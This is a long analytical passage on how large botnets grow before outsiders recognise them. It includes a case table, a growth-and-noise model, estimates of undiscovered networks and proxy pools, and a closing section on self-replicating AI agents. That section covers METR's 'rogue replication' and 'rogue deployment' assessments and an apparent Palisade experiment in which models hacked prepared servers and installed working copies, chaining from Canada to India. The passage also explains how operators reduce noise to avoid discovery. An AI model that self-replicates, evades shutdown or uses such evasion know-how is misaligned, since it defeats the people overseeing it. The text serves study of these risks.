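
These cases show that staying below a few hundred thousand devices does not guarantee that a botnet will escape discovery. They are weaker evidence about the size at which discovery becomes likely. If each bot has a one in 10,000 chance of exposing its network, as assumed earlier, outsiders would find about one in 70 networks of 143 bots, but nobody knows how many networks of that size exist.

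The discovery of LapDogs and the KV botnet is harder to attribute to this kind of luck. Their operators used them against organisations with the means and motive to investigate, and in both cases investigators traced an attack or a suspicious connection back to the relays. A network with ten times as many relays would not necessarily have given investigators a better lead. Relaying ordinary web traffic through TV boxes is much less likely to prompt such an investigation.

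These discoveries depended as much on the observers as on the targets. GreyNoise happened to have realistic copies of the targeted router, and Lumen could see traffic that most security firms cannot. Both also had reason to pursue what they found, since a hundred routers used by a foreign intelligence service justify months of work. They might spend little time on a network of the same size that a teenager had built to attack gaming servers.

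Researchers also tend to recognise a small network before they publish its size. Lumen had monitored KadNap, a proxy botnet mainly of ASUS routers, since August 2025. The botnet had grown past 14,000 devices by the time Lumen published its findings in March 2026.

Botnets found while small were not necessarily found early. LapDogs had at least 21 months to relay attacks, and Raptor Train had three years. Uren thinks even the KV botnet was caught unusually quickly. He compares it with QTRouter, a relay network whose domains American authorities seized in August 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms Operated and Used by China* (2026) lists NASA, the Federal Reserve and the U.S. Senate among the victims of the group behind QTRouter. That group had worked for the Chinese government since at least 2018, but Lumen had been tracking its network for only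 about a year. QTRouter's start date is unknown, so the network could have gone unrecognised for up to seven years, or longer.

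## How growth rate and noise per machine set the size at discovery

The table lists the main cases by starting date, with undated ones last.

| Botnet | Start | Recognition | Size at recognition | Size at takedown | Unit | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sality | 2003 | 2003 | Not known | Over 15,000 (2026) | Live machines | Infected program files |
| Qakbot | 2007 or 2008 | 2007 or 2008 | Not known | Tens of thousands (2023) | Live computers | Captured malware |
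| Conficker | November 2008 | One or two days later | Over 100,000 | No full takedown | Addresses scanning in an hour | Scanning |
| 911 S5 | 2014 | By 2022 | Not known | 19 million (to July 2022) | Addresses over its lifetime | Outside research; card fraud |
| Emotet | By June 2014 | June 2014 | Not known | 1.6 million (2021) | Computers over ten months | Spam |
| VPNFilter | 2016 | August 2017 or earlier | Not known | At least 500,000 (2018) | Infected devices | One home router |
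| Mirai | August 2016 | Late August 2016 | 65,000 to 200,000 (estimate) | No single takedown | Devices scanning at once | Samples from system administrators |
| Popa | May 2020 | February 2025, in part | Not known | At least 2 million (2026) | Devices | A component of Vo1d; copying of websites |
| Raptor Train | May 2020 | July 2023 | Over 60,000 | About 30,000 (2024) | Live devices | Inquiry into hijacked routers |
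| KV botnet | February 2022 | 2022 or 2023 | About 900 | Hundreds, US only (2023–24) | Bots active in a month | An odd malware server |
| LapDogs | September 2023 | By June 2025 | Over 1,000 | None known | Infected devices | A false police certificate |
| BadBox 2.0 | After the 2024 disruption | By March 2025 | About 1 million | Over 10 million (July 2025) | Devices | Likeness to the first BadBox |
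| Kimwolf | August or October 2025 | By 24 October 2025 | Not known | Not known separately (2026) | Devices | A captured sample |
| AyySSHush | Unknown | March 2025 | Not known | None known | Routers | Three web requests |
| XCPE | Unknown | By November 2026 | Not known | Over 1.3 million (2026) | Devices | Inspection of TV boxes |
| skynox7 devices | Unknown | October 2026 | At least 143 | None known | Devices | Research after an intrusion |

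### A model of growth and recognition

Only seven of these sixteen botnets have even a rough size estimate at recognition, and those estimates range from 143 devices to about a million. A simple model, which is this reference's own calculation and not a published result, helps explain the range.

Suppose a botnet starts with one bot and grows exponentially at rate $g$, so that after $t$ hours it has $N=e^{gt}$ bots. Its doubling time is $T=\ln 2/g$. Suppose also that each hour, each bot has the same small chance $\lambda$ of producing the evidence that leads an outsider to recognise the botnet. This $\lambda$ is the noise per machine.

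The chance per hour for the whole network is $\lambda N$, which rises as the botnet grows. Adding it up from the start gives the accumulated hazard:

$$H=\int_0^t \lambda e^{gs}\,ds=\frac{\lambda(N-1)}{g}$$

The chance that nobody has recognised the botnet yet is $e^{-H}$. It falls to one half when $H=\ln 2$, so the median size at recognition is

$$N_{1/2}=1+\frac{g\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.00001 per bot-hour, a single bot would run for an average of 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, before it led to the botnet's discovery. If the botnet doubles every 76 minutes, roughly Mirai's early pace, the median size at discovery is about 38,000 bots, which it reaches after 19 hours. If it doubles every 30 days, the median is about 68 bots, which it reaches after six months.

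Outsiders find the faster-growing network sooner, but it is then more than 500 times larger than the slower one is when found. For either network, the chance of recognition reaches one half once the bots have run for a combined total of about 69,000 hours. The fast network accumulates half of those bot-hours in the last 76 minutes before that point, when it is already very large.

Individual cases can fall far from the median. The fast network has a 10% chance of being recognised before it reaches 5,800 bots and a 10% chance of passing 126,000 unrecognised. The slow network's median of 68 is a rough figure, because a botnet of a few dozen machines rarely grows along a smooth curve.

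### What a delay costs

In the model, recognition happens the moment the evidence appears, but in practice someone has to notice the evidence and work out what it means, and a response takes longer still. If the botnet keeps doubling every $T$, a delay of $L$ multiplies its size by $2^{L/T}$.

| Delay | Doubling every 76 minutes | Doubling every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38,000 | 68 |
| 4 hours | 340,000 | 68 |
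| 1 day | 19 billion | 69 |
| 30 days | No meaningful figure | 135 |

A week's delay in examining the evidence hardly changes the final size of a slow network. LapDogs grew from one surviving device to about 1,000 in 21 months, doubling about every two months on average, so waiting another month to investigate would have let it grow by about 40%. For the fast network, a four-hour delay affects the final size more than almost any improvement the analyst could make to the sensors.

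The first public report of Mirai came 30 days after the botnet's first trace. If Mirai had kept doubling every 76 minutes, it would have doubled 568 times by then, so something other than detection must have slowed its growth.

### When vulnerable machines run out

No worm can infect 19 billion machines, which is more than four times the number of IPv4 addresses. Suppose there are only $K$ vulnerable machines and the growth rate falls in proportion to the share already infected. The median size at recognition becomes

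$$N_{1/2}\approx K\left(1-2^{-g/(\lambda K)}\right)$$

With a very large $K$, this gives the same answer as before. But if $K$ is much smaller than $g/\lambda$, which is about 55,000 for the fast network, the botnet infects nearly every vulnerable machine before the chance of recognition reaches one half. The fast network's median size is about 37,000 with 1 million vulnerable machines, 32,000 with 100,000, and 9,800, or nearly all of them, with 10,000.

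Slammer, the 2003 database worm that doubled every 8.5 seconds, is the extreme case. At the illustrative noise level and with an unlimited supply of vulnerable machines, its median size at recognition would have been about 20 million. But it had only about 75,000 machines to infect and reached most of them in ten minutes. At that noise level, it would then have stayed the same size for most of an hour before the chance of recognition reached one half. Slammer was far noisier than that, but a defender who found it after ten minutes would still have learned how many vulnerable servers there were and almost nothing about the size at which worms become visible.

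Conficker's size at recognition probably has the same problem. By Aben's hourly counts, the worm doubled about every 56 minutes on average between its first probe and that afternoon, but it had nearly stopped growing before anyone reported it.

Conficker had not run out of unpatched computers, however. The Rendon Group cites an estimate by the security firm Qualys that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. Conficker A could reach only some of them. Aben found its random scanning covered just a quarter of all addresses, probably because of a bug that fixed two of the 32 bits in every address it generated. Many other computers must have been behind routers or firewalls that blocked the attack. Symantec also thought researchers might have slowed the worm by cutting off access to a file it downloaded from an outside website.

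The number of machines a botnet can infect depends on how it attacks them. Conficker B and a later Mirai variant each reached many more machines by adding new methods of infection.

There is some evidence that botnets using similar methods run into similar limits, as one would expect. Antonakakis and colleagues compare Mirai's 200,000 to 300,000 devices with the 420,000 in Carna, an earlier botnet that also relied on default passwords. *Large-scale activity of “Dysphoria” botnet targeting IoT devices detected*, an alert from Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team, puts that newer, password-guessing botnet at about 200,000. These sizes may reflect the number of badly protected devices within reach, although Dysphoria also exploits software flaws and that number must have changed a lot since 2016.

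Internet providers can also shrink the supply of machines available to a botnet. Between September 2016 and February 2017, Mirai lost 98.5% of its bots at Telefónica Colombia and 90.2% at the Vietnamese provider VNPT. Antonakakis and colleagues think these companies may have acted against it.

### Comparing the cases in bot-hours

If every botnet made the same amount of noise per machine, outsiders would recognise each one after roughly the same number of bot-hours, however fast it grew. The estimates below are very rough but good enough to test this prediction.

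| Botnet | Time before recognition | Assumed size | Bot-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV botnet, relays only | 5 to 22 months | About 100 | 0.4 to 1.6 million |
| Conficker | 1 to 2 days | Rising to about 115,000 | 1 to 3 million |
| LapDogs | 21 months | Rising to 1,000 | About 6 million |
| Kimwolf | 3 to 12 weeks | Rising to 500,000 | 20 to 80 million |
| Mirai | About 26 days | 65,000 to 200,000 | 40 to 80 million |
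| Raptor Train | About 3 years | Up to 10,000, then 60,000 | Up to 300 million |
| 911 S5 | About 8 years | Rising to between 400,000 and 2.5 million | 14 to 88 billion |

Kimwolf's range of doubling times is wide because sources disagree about when it started. Krebs on Security (2026) dates its first activity to 1 October, about two months later than Synthient does. To reach half a million devices by 24 October, it would have had to double every 4.3 days if it started in early August, or every 1.2 days if it started in October. The half million is a guess, since nobody published a count from that month.

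All seven botnets ran for far more than 69,000 bot-hours before anyone recognised them, so the illustrative $\lambda$ is probably too high for botnets like these. A $\lambda$ of one in a million per bot-hour would be closer for the KV botnet's relays and Conficker, and the value for 911 S5 was below one in 10 billion.

Luck could explain some of the differences. In the model, two botnets with identical noise would differ by a factor of 20 or more about one time in ten. The KV relays, Conficker and LapDogs could therefore all have had the same noise per machine, even though they worked in completely different ways. The gap between Conficker and 911 S5, a factor of several thousand, is much too large for luck to explain. It would be smaller if someone had recognised 911 S5 years before 2022, but it would still be large even if they had done so after its first year.

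The evidence only partly supports the model's claim that faster-growing botnets are larger at discovery. Conficker doubled roughly 1,600 times as fast as LapDogs and was about 100 times larger when it was recognized. It might have been larger still if it had not stopped growing. But 911 S5 and XCPE took years to grow and still became enormous, so growth rate alone is a poor guide to size at discovery.

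### When noise is not constant

Noise per machine can jump when the operator uses the botnet. If 100,000 bots relay traffic quietly, with a $\lambda$ of one in 100 million, the chance of recognition is one in 1,000 each hour, and the botnet has even odds of lasting 29 days. If the operator then orders an attack that raises the noise a thousandfold, the chance of recognition in the next hour is 63%. The size at discovery is then the botnet's size when the operator decided to attack.

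Operators differ widely in how often they use their botnets to attack. Aisuru's operators issued hundreds of thousands of attack commands, whereas Kapko reports that CrowdStrike attributed only three denial-of-service attacks to Sality in 23 years. QiAnXin XLab already had a sample of Kimwolf when its operators issued a burst of attack commands in November 2025.

A botnet's noise leads to discovery sooner when defenders are already watching for it. People recognised Conficker so fast partly because they were expecting it. The Rendon Group reports that during a meeting of the International Botnet Task Force, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that Conficker later used, and the members agreed to watch closely for a worm. At least three other pieces of malware used the flaw before Conficker did. Conficker would probably have gone unrecognised for longer if it had exploited a flaw that nobody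 was discussing.

Each bot becomes much easier to recognise once researchers know a distinguishing mark, as with Mirai's fingerprint. Daily Security Review's *China-Linked JDY Botnet Hits 1,500 Devices Targeting U.S. Military* reports that some of JDY's scans always came from port 19000, which let researchers identify and track them.

### Observers who share their records

The model assumes that one piece of evidence is enough for an observer to recognize a botnet. If an observer instead needs two pieces, and ten observers each collect a tenth of the evidence without sharing it, the median size at recognition is 2.5 times what it would be if they pooled it. With 100 observers each collecting a hundredth, it is 7.3 times the pooled size.

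The discovery of the skynox7 devices began with this kind of pooling, when an organisation compared its sign-in logs with GreyNoise's list of malicious addresses. Without the list, it would have had less reason to investigate ordinary home addresses.

Many organisations can hold evidence of a botnet without any of them recognising it. According to Krebs on Security, the security firm Infoblox found that nearly 25% of its customers had looked up a Kimwolf-related domain since 1 October 2025. Until somebody connected those domains with malware, each customer had at most an unfamiliar name in its DNS records.

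### Sudden growth and the noise of recruitment

Some botnets start with far more than one bot. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the operators used Aisuru to seed Kimwolf, and Mirai had 834 devices scanning within a minute of its appearance. If a botnet starts with $N_0$ bots, the median size at recognition becomes

$$N_{1/2}=N_0+\frac{g\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

The starting size makes little difference to a fast worm, but a slow network seeded with 10,000 bots would have a median size at discovery of at least 10,000 rather than 68.

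Raptor Train shows a different problem with smooth growth. If it had 10,000 devices for its first three years, it would have accumulated about 270 million bot-hours in that time, while a month at 60,000 adds only 43 million. With constant noise per machine, discovery would have been about six times as likely in those three years as in the month of rapid growth, yet Lumen found the botnet within weeks of the expansion. The botnet may have been much smaller than 10,000 for most of the first three years, the new campaign may have produced more evidence than the existing bots did, or Lumen may have been lucky.

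Recruiting a machine often is the noisiest thing a botnet does, especially when it involves scanning or sending malicious email. Suppose that each new infection has a chance $\mu$ of exposing the botnet, in addition to the noise from bots that have already joined. The median then becomes

$$N_{1/2}=1+\frac{\ln 2}{\lambda/g+\mu}$$

If $\mu$ is one in 10,000, the fast network's median size at discovery falls from 38,000 to about 5,900, while the slow network's stays at about 67. The median cannot exceed about 7,000, however fast the botnet grows. Growth rate therefore matters much less when most of the noise comes from recruitment, as it probably did for Emotet, than when most of it comes from what the bots do afterwards.

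### When a few bots make most of the noise

Noise also varies among bots in the same botnet. Antonakakis and colleagues estimated that about half of Mirai's bots sent fewer than 10,000 probes each, about 12 of which reached Merit's telescope, while others sent far more. Aben describes a computer infected with Conficker that made so few connections that it might not have appeared in either telescope or sinkhole data. He thought a significant share of infected machines could have escaped both.

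Differences in noise between machines matter most in small botnets. Suppose that only one bot in 1,000 makes any noise, but each noisy bot has a 1% chance per hour of exposing the botnet. The average noise is still 0.00001 per bot-hour. The fast-growing botnet's median size at discovery hardly changes, because a botnet of 38,000 would contain about 38 noisy bots. But the slow-growing botnet's median rises from 68 to about 760, because a botnet of 68 has a 93% chance of containing no noisy bots.

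Lumen found the KV botnet through one relay's long connection to Guam, and the FBI came to investigate VPNFilter through one home router. An operator could do more to avoid discovery by keeping machines like these out of the botnet than by slightly reducing the noise from every other bot.

### How lower noise raises the threshold

In the basic model, dividing the noise per machine by ten makes the median size at recognition almost exactly ten times larger. The table assumes an unlimited supply of vulnerable machines.

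| Noise per bot-hour | Doubling every 76 minutes | Every day | Every week | Every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 38,000 | 2,000 | 290 | 68 |
| 1 in 1 million | 380,000 | 20,000 | 2,900 | 670 |
| 1 in 10 million | 3.8 million | 200,000 | 29,000 | 6,700 |
| 1 in 100 million | 38 million | 2 million | 290,000 | 67,000 |

Any exponentially growing botnet becomes ten times larger after 3.3 doublings, which take about four hours for the fast network and 100 days for the slow one.

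Operators try to reduce the noise each machine makes. XLab thinks Aisuru's operators developed Kimwolf as a separate program because security products were detecting too many Aisuru samples. It found that very few antivirus products recognised Kimwolf. Conficker limited its use of the computer and the network so that owners would not notice a slowdown. Its second version also avoided connecting to known decoys and to domains linked with security researchers.

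But making a botnet quieter can also slow its growth. Suppose a worm finds all its victims by scanning, scanning is its only source of noise, and its operator cuts the scanning rate to a tenth. The noise and the growth rate both fall by a factor of ten, so the median size, which depends on $g/\lambda$, stays the same. The fast network would still reach a median size of about 38,000, but after eight days rather than 19 hours.

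Proxy networks largely avoid this problem because they can grow without their bots making more noise. A factory can install malware on another 100,000 TV boxes while the boxes already in people's homes keep relaying traffic as before. At a noise level of one in 10 billion, a network that doubled every 30 days would have a median size at recognition of about 6.7 million devices, which it would reach in just under two years. 911 S5 grew more slowly and seems to have been quieter still.

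## What undiscovered botnets do to the evidence

Outsiders eventually recognised every botnet in that comparison, but a detection threshold also depends on the ones they missed. The growth model can't correct for this, because its noise levels came from recognised botnets, which are probably noisier than the missed ones.

### One record, two thresholds

Suppose $n$ botnets of a certain size have existed and outsiders have recognised a share $p$ of them. The number on record is then

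$$k=np$$

Researchers can count $k$, but the threshold depends on $p$, and many combinations of $n$ and $p$ give the same $k$. Here are two imaginary worlds in which botnets come in only three sizes.

| Bots | Botnets on record in both worlds | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 exist, 50% recognised | 1,000 exist, 1% recognised |
| 10,000 | 8 | 10 exist, 80% recognised | 80 exist, 10% recognised |
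| 100,000 | 4 | 4 exist, 100% recognised | 8 exist, 50% recognised |

The detection threshold is 1,000 bots in World A and 100,000 in World B, yet researchers in both have the same 22 cases. World A has 12 undiscovered botnets with a total of 30,000 bots, while World B has 1,066 with a total of 2.1 million. Researchers could not work out which world they live in from ten more years of discoveries, because new cases would appear in the same proportions in both.

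Outsiders have found a group of 143 hijacked devices, and 911 S5 ran for about eight years before anyone exposed it. These cases show that both outcomes are possible, but not how common they are.

The record also overrepresents quick discoveries. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) compares this sort of problem to the study of damaged aircraft, in which engineers see only the damage that planes survive. Suppose half of all botnets take two years to recognise and the other half take eight. Of those that started in 2022, only the faster half could be on record by the end of 2026, so the average delay would appear to be two years when it is really five. Botnets discovered later have usually had more time to grow, so the average recorded size at recognition is probably too low for recent botnets as well. Medical researchers have a milder version of this problem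 when some patients outlive a study, because they know how many patients are still alive, whereas the number of undiscovered botnets is unknown.

Some botnets are missing from the public record even though somebody has recognised them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes five steps by which an incident enters a public database: someone must detect the harm, attribute it correctly, keep a record and report it, and the database must then pick up the report. Botnets go through much the same steps. If 70% of cases passed each step, only 17% would reach the public record.

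### Carna

Carna is on record because its builder chose to describe it. In the anonymous account *Internet Census 2012*, the builder says the project began as a joke about trying the login "root" with the password "root" on random internet addresses. The builder calculated that one device scanning ten addresses a second would find another open device within an hour. If each new device joined the scan, about 16.5 doublings would reach 100,000 devices.

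The Carna botnet reached about 100,000 devices within a day. It grew to about 420,000 once its author adapted the program to more kinds of hardware, and about 85% of those devices were available at any time. The author used the botnet from March to December 2012 to survey the whole IPv4 internet, apparently out of curiosity and for fun.

Carna's operator connected to the bots directly, and scanned every address for Telnet once a day to find those that had restarted or moved. The bots didn't call a command server, so defenders had no command domain to take over. But in three months of mid-2012, the bots sent about 4 trillion probes to test which services each address offered. A network telescope covering one address in 256, as UCSD's did in 2011, should have received roughly 16 billion of them.

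An email to a security mailing list announced the census on 17 March 2013. CAIDA's *Carna Botnet Scans* describes how the telescope's operators searched their stored traffic for the combination of four packets that Nmap, a common scanning program, sends to check whether a machine is online. The daily number of these packets rose sharply between April and September 2012, consistent with the census author's logs.

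Other Nmap users could have sent some of those packets, but an error in the logs is further evidence of the scan. The logs listed many of the telescope's addresses as working web servers, which they could not have been. For those addresses, one of the four packets never reached the telescope, and CAIDA suspects that proxies near the bots intercepted it and replied. The scan therefore very likely took place, although the figure of 420,000 devices is still the author's own.

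If the figure is right, Carna ran for more than 2 billion bot-hours before the announcement, about 30 to 60 times Mirai's total before it was recognised. Someone may have recognised Carna privately, since its author left a file on the devices describing the project and giving a contact address. A malicious bot called Aidra was also spreading through the same kind of device at the time, so an analyst who noticed extra Telnet scanning could easily have attributed all of it to Aidra.

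### The Star Wars accounts

A network of more than 350,000 fake Twitter accounts was discovered by accident. The case shows that a large automated population can go unnoticed for a long time, even on a platform that keeps records of every member. Because the accounts were not infected machines, it is not evidence about how malware spreads.

Echeverria and Zhou were studying where people tweet from when they found the botnet described in *Discovery, Retrieval, and Analysis of the 'Star Wars' Botnet in Twitter* (2017). In early 2015 they picked 1% of Twitter's possible account numbers at random, which gave them about 6 million English-language users. When they plotted the tweets that had a location, they saw two rectangles, one over North America and one over Europe, thinly filled with tweets from seas, deserts and frozen land.

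Many of the tweets in those empty places were random quotations from Star Wars novels. They led to 3,244 suspicious accounts in the sample, and a simple text classifier then found 356,957 across Twitter. All of these accounts were created between 20 June and 14 July 2013.

The accounts lacked most of the features bot detectors looked for at the time. None had tweeted more than 11 times, and they never posted links or mentioned other users. The false locations were presumably meant to make them look more human. Echeverria and Zhou think a computer would have had trouble spotting the rectangles, which were obvious to a person looking at the map. Their work on these accounts led them to a second network of more than 500,000 accounts. In their report on that network, *Discovery of the Twitter Bursty Botnet* (2017), they treat the first discovery as a sign of how limited the existing detection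 methods were.

A random sample can include members of a small botnet without anyone recognising them. The 1% sample would have included about ten accounts from a botnet of 1,000. If they had tweeted with a location as often as the Star Wars accounts, which averaged between three and four such tweets each, those ten would have added about 35 dots to a map of 20 million tweets, too few for anyone to see a rectangle.

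### Estimating the missing botnets from two lists

The comparison of two lists of Conficker addresses gave an estimate of one botnet's size. The same method, called capture–recapture, could in principle estimate how many botnets exist. If one observer knows of $n_1$ botnets, another knows of $n_2$, and $m$ are on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one security firm has found 40 botnets and another has found 30, with 12 in common. The first firm has found 12 of the second firm's 30, or 40%. If it has also found 40% of all botnets, there are 100 in total. The two firms have found 58 between them, which leaves 42 undiscovered.

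The method fails if both firms are good at finding the same botnets. Suppose there are really 200, of which 100 scan noisily and 100 relay traffic quietly, and neither firm can detect the quiet ones. The firms' lists could be exactly the same as before, and the estimate would still be 100, which is correct for the noisy botnets but leaves out every quiet one. If the firms found a few quiet botnets, the estimate would be closer but normally still too low.

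Lists of proxy addresses show how strong this effect can be. IPinfo's *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground* reports that about nine in ten addresses in IPIDEA's network also appeared in supposedly competing services. If two services each had a million addresses and shared 900,000 of them, the estimate would be 1.1 million. That might be a good estimate of the pool they both sell from, but it would not include devices outside that pool.

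Lists can also overlap too little. GreyNoise's *The Invisible Army* found no shared addresses between two groups of infected home machines. According to Help Net Security's *Residential proxies make a mockery of IP-based defenses*, one group was Windows computers with old worm infections, and the other was devices such as routers and cameras that botnets had recruited through Telnet. When $m=0$, the formula has no finite answer. A standard correction adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, but for two lists of 1,000 with no overlap it gives about a million, which depends only on the length of the lists.

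Weaver (2010), in *Hierarchical Models for Indirect Observation in Botnet Population Estimation*, notes that the simple method requires a population that doesn't change and whose members are all equally easy to catch. Botnets meet neither condition. If police dismantle some of the botnets on the first list before anyone compiles the second, the overlap shrinks and the estimate comes out too high.

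The share that goes undiscovered also depends on what researchers count. *Fishing for phishes* (2007) applied the method to two lists of fraudulent websites collected over 80 days. It estimated that the lists had captured about 40% of the scams but 80% of the blocks of 256 neighbouring addresses that hosted them. A list of botnets could likewise miss most of the operators even if it included most of the infected networks.

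The result doesn't show whether the lists favour the same cases. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a three-list version of the method on the logs of AI agents, where the true number of actions was known. When the simulated logs lost records at random, the 95% interval contained the true number about 95% of the time. When they lost a fifth more of the actions that one of the three logs could never record, the interval was hardly any wider but contained the true number only 19% of the time.

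A better second list would come from a method that doesn't depend on the first. In *BotScan*, Alam, Jain and colleagues (2026) sent imitation bot messages to internet addresses and recorded which ones answered like a command server. They found 896 live servers, and 112 of them (one in eight) were missing from three widely used threat lists. This is a useful measure of what those lists miss, but only for known malware, because the researchers copied the messages from captured samples. They also searched mainly near servers that others had already reported.

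### Stored traffic and random inspection

Searching old traffic can rule out a particular kind of hidden botnet. The search for Mirai's fingerprint found almost nothing from before August 2016, so it is very unlikely that a sizable earlier botnet used the same scanning code. The search could not have found a botnet that scanned differently or didn't scan at all.

Botnets often go undiscovered for reasons other than a shortage of data. *Hunting in the Dark* (2025) studied Crackonosh, a botnet whose machines are spread thinly across many networks. Even a telescope of about 1,000 addresses collected enough packets for one of the study's statistical tests in only three hours, and larger telescopes gave faster and more confident results. But the researchers tested their methods on a known botnet, which is much easier than deciding which of thousands of traffic anomalies is worth a month of work.

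The search of an antivirus archive for attacks that exploited software flaws before they were disclosed comes closer to measuring a hidden share. Of the flaws it found, 61% had been used in previously unknown attacks. But the search covers only flaws that were later disclosed, and the attacks did not necessarily involve botnets.

Inspecting devices at random would not require a known pattern in network traffic. If a share $p$ of devices is infected, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen devices are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so a random sample of 3,000 devices that are all clean would suggest that at most about 0.1% of all devices are infected.

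The Digital Citizens Alliance (2026), an American non-profit, says US homes contain more than 2 billion connected devices, so 0.1% of them, or 2 million, could be infected without contradicting the sample. Lowering that limit to 100,000 would take about 60,000 inspections. The inspectors would also have to recognise unfamiliar malware, and if they missed it half the time, the limits would double.

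Investigators normally choose suspicious devices instead. The Digital Citizens Alliance had researchers buy popular Android streaming boxes, and they found that the boxes immediately connected to servers in China and accepted commands to install software. This method finds infected products much more efficiently, but it can't show what share of all devices is infected.

### Twenty million American connections

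In June 2026 the Digital Citizens Alliance estimated that residential proxy networks include more than 20 million US internet connections. Its announcement also makes the weaker claim that the connections are "exposed to exploitation". *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the investigators examined seven proxy providers and tracked 26 million home addresses over 30 days. Neither account explains how the investigators got from 26 million addresses to 20 million connections.

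The estimate is useful because the investigators looked at what proxy services had for sale. An infected device can appear in such a total even if nobody has identified its malware, so the total includes undiscovered botnets that sell through those services. If the estimate is roughly right, it also puts an upper limit on how many American connections any one of those botnets could have had at the time, though not on the size of botnets that operators keep for themselves.

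The total does not show how many botnets there are. It could come from twenty botnets with a million connections each or from 2,000 with 10,000 each. Counting brands helps little, because Comcast found groups of compromised devices, which it calls "herds", supplying a marketplace of resellers. Nearly half of the 26 million addresses appeared at more than one provider. According to iTnews' *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem*, one address can appear in as many as 101 pools.

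Researchers can't assume that the proxy addresses left after removing known botnets belong to undiscovered ones, because some people join proxy networks knowingly, including students who earn money by sharing their connection through a service called Honeygain. Bitsight's *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems* describes matching proxy addresses against the company's records of compromised machines. This can identify devices with malware that Bitsight already tracks, but the unmatched devices could belong either to willing participants or to a botnet that nobody has found.

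Other totals vary widely. iTnews reports that IPinfo saw nearly 79 million addresses worldwide in 90 days at six providers, while Krebs on Security quotes the proxy-tracking firm Spur as saying it saw 250 million in 90 days. The two firms may have tracked different providers, and address churn must have inflated both figures. The sellers' own claims are even less reliable. IPIDEA advertised more than a million proxies in Australia and New Zealand, but Synthient saw only 50,902 of its addresses there in a week.

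### Whether operators have to reveal themselves to profit

One reason to doubt that very large botnets remain hidden is that an idle botnet earns nothing. To make money, its operator has to send spam, attack someone, steal something or sell access, and each of these gives outsiders evidence of the botnet. Infected devices also restart, break or get replaced, so an operator who waits too long may have to recruit a new botnet.

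This argument works well for botnets that make money by causing obvious harm. A million machines sending spam or flooding websites would create many victims with a reason to investigate, so they probably could not continue for years without someone recognising a botnet. Such a botnet could still become very large before being recognised, since a fast worm can infect 100,000 machines before its operator has tried to earn anything.

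The argument is much weaker for proxy networks, because 911 S5 sold access openly for years before outsiders exposed how it got its devices. An operator with millions of bots could also rent out a small part of the network at a time.

Fake accounts can become more valuable after sitting inactive for a long time. Echeverria and Zhou note that older Twitter accounts sell for more, and they found one user with 15,955 Star Wars accounts as followers. They think the botnet's owner had probably already sold some of the accounts as followers. If so, the network was making money for years before anyone outside recognised it. Infected devices don't gain value with age in the same way, so the Star Wars case is weaker evidence about ordinary botnets.

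Some operators don't need a profit. Carna's author wanted to map the internet, and the state-backed groups behind the KV botnet and Raptor Train wanted cover for espionage. Such operators may have little use for millions of devices, but at least one, Carna's author, wanted hundreds of thousands.

The belief that botnet operators must generate detectable activity also comes partly from studying the ones who were caught. The profit argument makes a large undiscovered botnet used for spam or attacks unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against an undiscovered botnet of a million or more relays, especially if a well-known proxy service already sells access to them.

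## What the cases suggest about self-replicating AI agents

Every botnet described so far had a human operator, at least at first, who decided how it spread and what its bots did. AI agents might be able to make those decisions themselves. An agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or browsing websites, and checking the results.

In a 2024 analysis, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, used the term "rogue replication" for AI agents acquiring computing power, keeping it and evading shutdown without human help. The idea goes back to a 2023 METR report, which *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) quotes. METR thought that agents spread over hidden clusters of computers would be hard to shut down. That raises the question of how large a population of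 such agents could get before somebody noticed it.

METR's later assessments have become less reassuring. In its late 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered rogue replication very unlikely within six months if progress stayed on trend. It expected agents to struggle to keep their resources while police and fraud investigators were looking for them. Those six months have now passed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. METR expected their robustness to increase substantially within months. This risk is related to self-replication but not the same, because a rogue deployment doesn't have to spread to new computers.

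### Copying from server to server

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at the security lab Palisade Research put an agent on one server and told it to break into another and set up a working copy there. A copy consisted of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the prompt, and the harness (the software that lets the model run commands). An attempt succeeded if the copy answered requests.

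This was a controlled test with easy targets. Each ran a web application with one planted flaw and had no security software. The agent was given a target server but had to find the flaw itself.

| Model | Refusals | Attempts | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 | 47 | 0 |
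| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 46 | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 | 48 | 16 (33%) |

The percentages leave out refusals. With refusals included, GPT-5.4 produced a working copy only 15% of the time. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model, which anyone can download. Only the Qwen agents in the experiment were strictly self-replicating.

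The researchers also started Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada and left it to spread. It copied itself to the United States, that copy attacked a server in Finland, and the Finnish copy attacked one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened, but the researchers had prepared the targets and arranged for each copy to find the next one.

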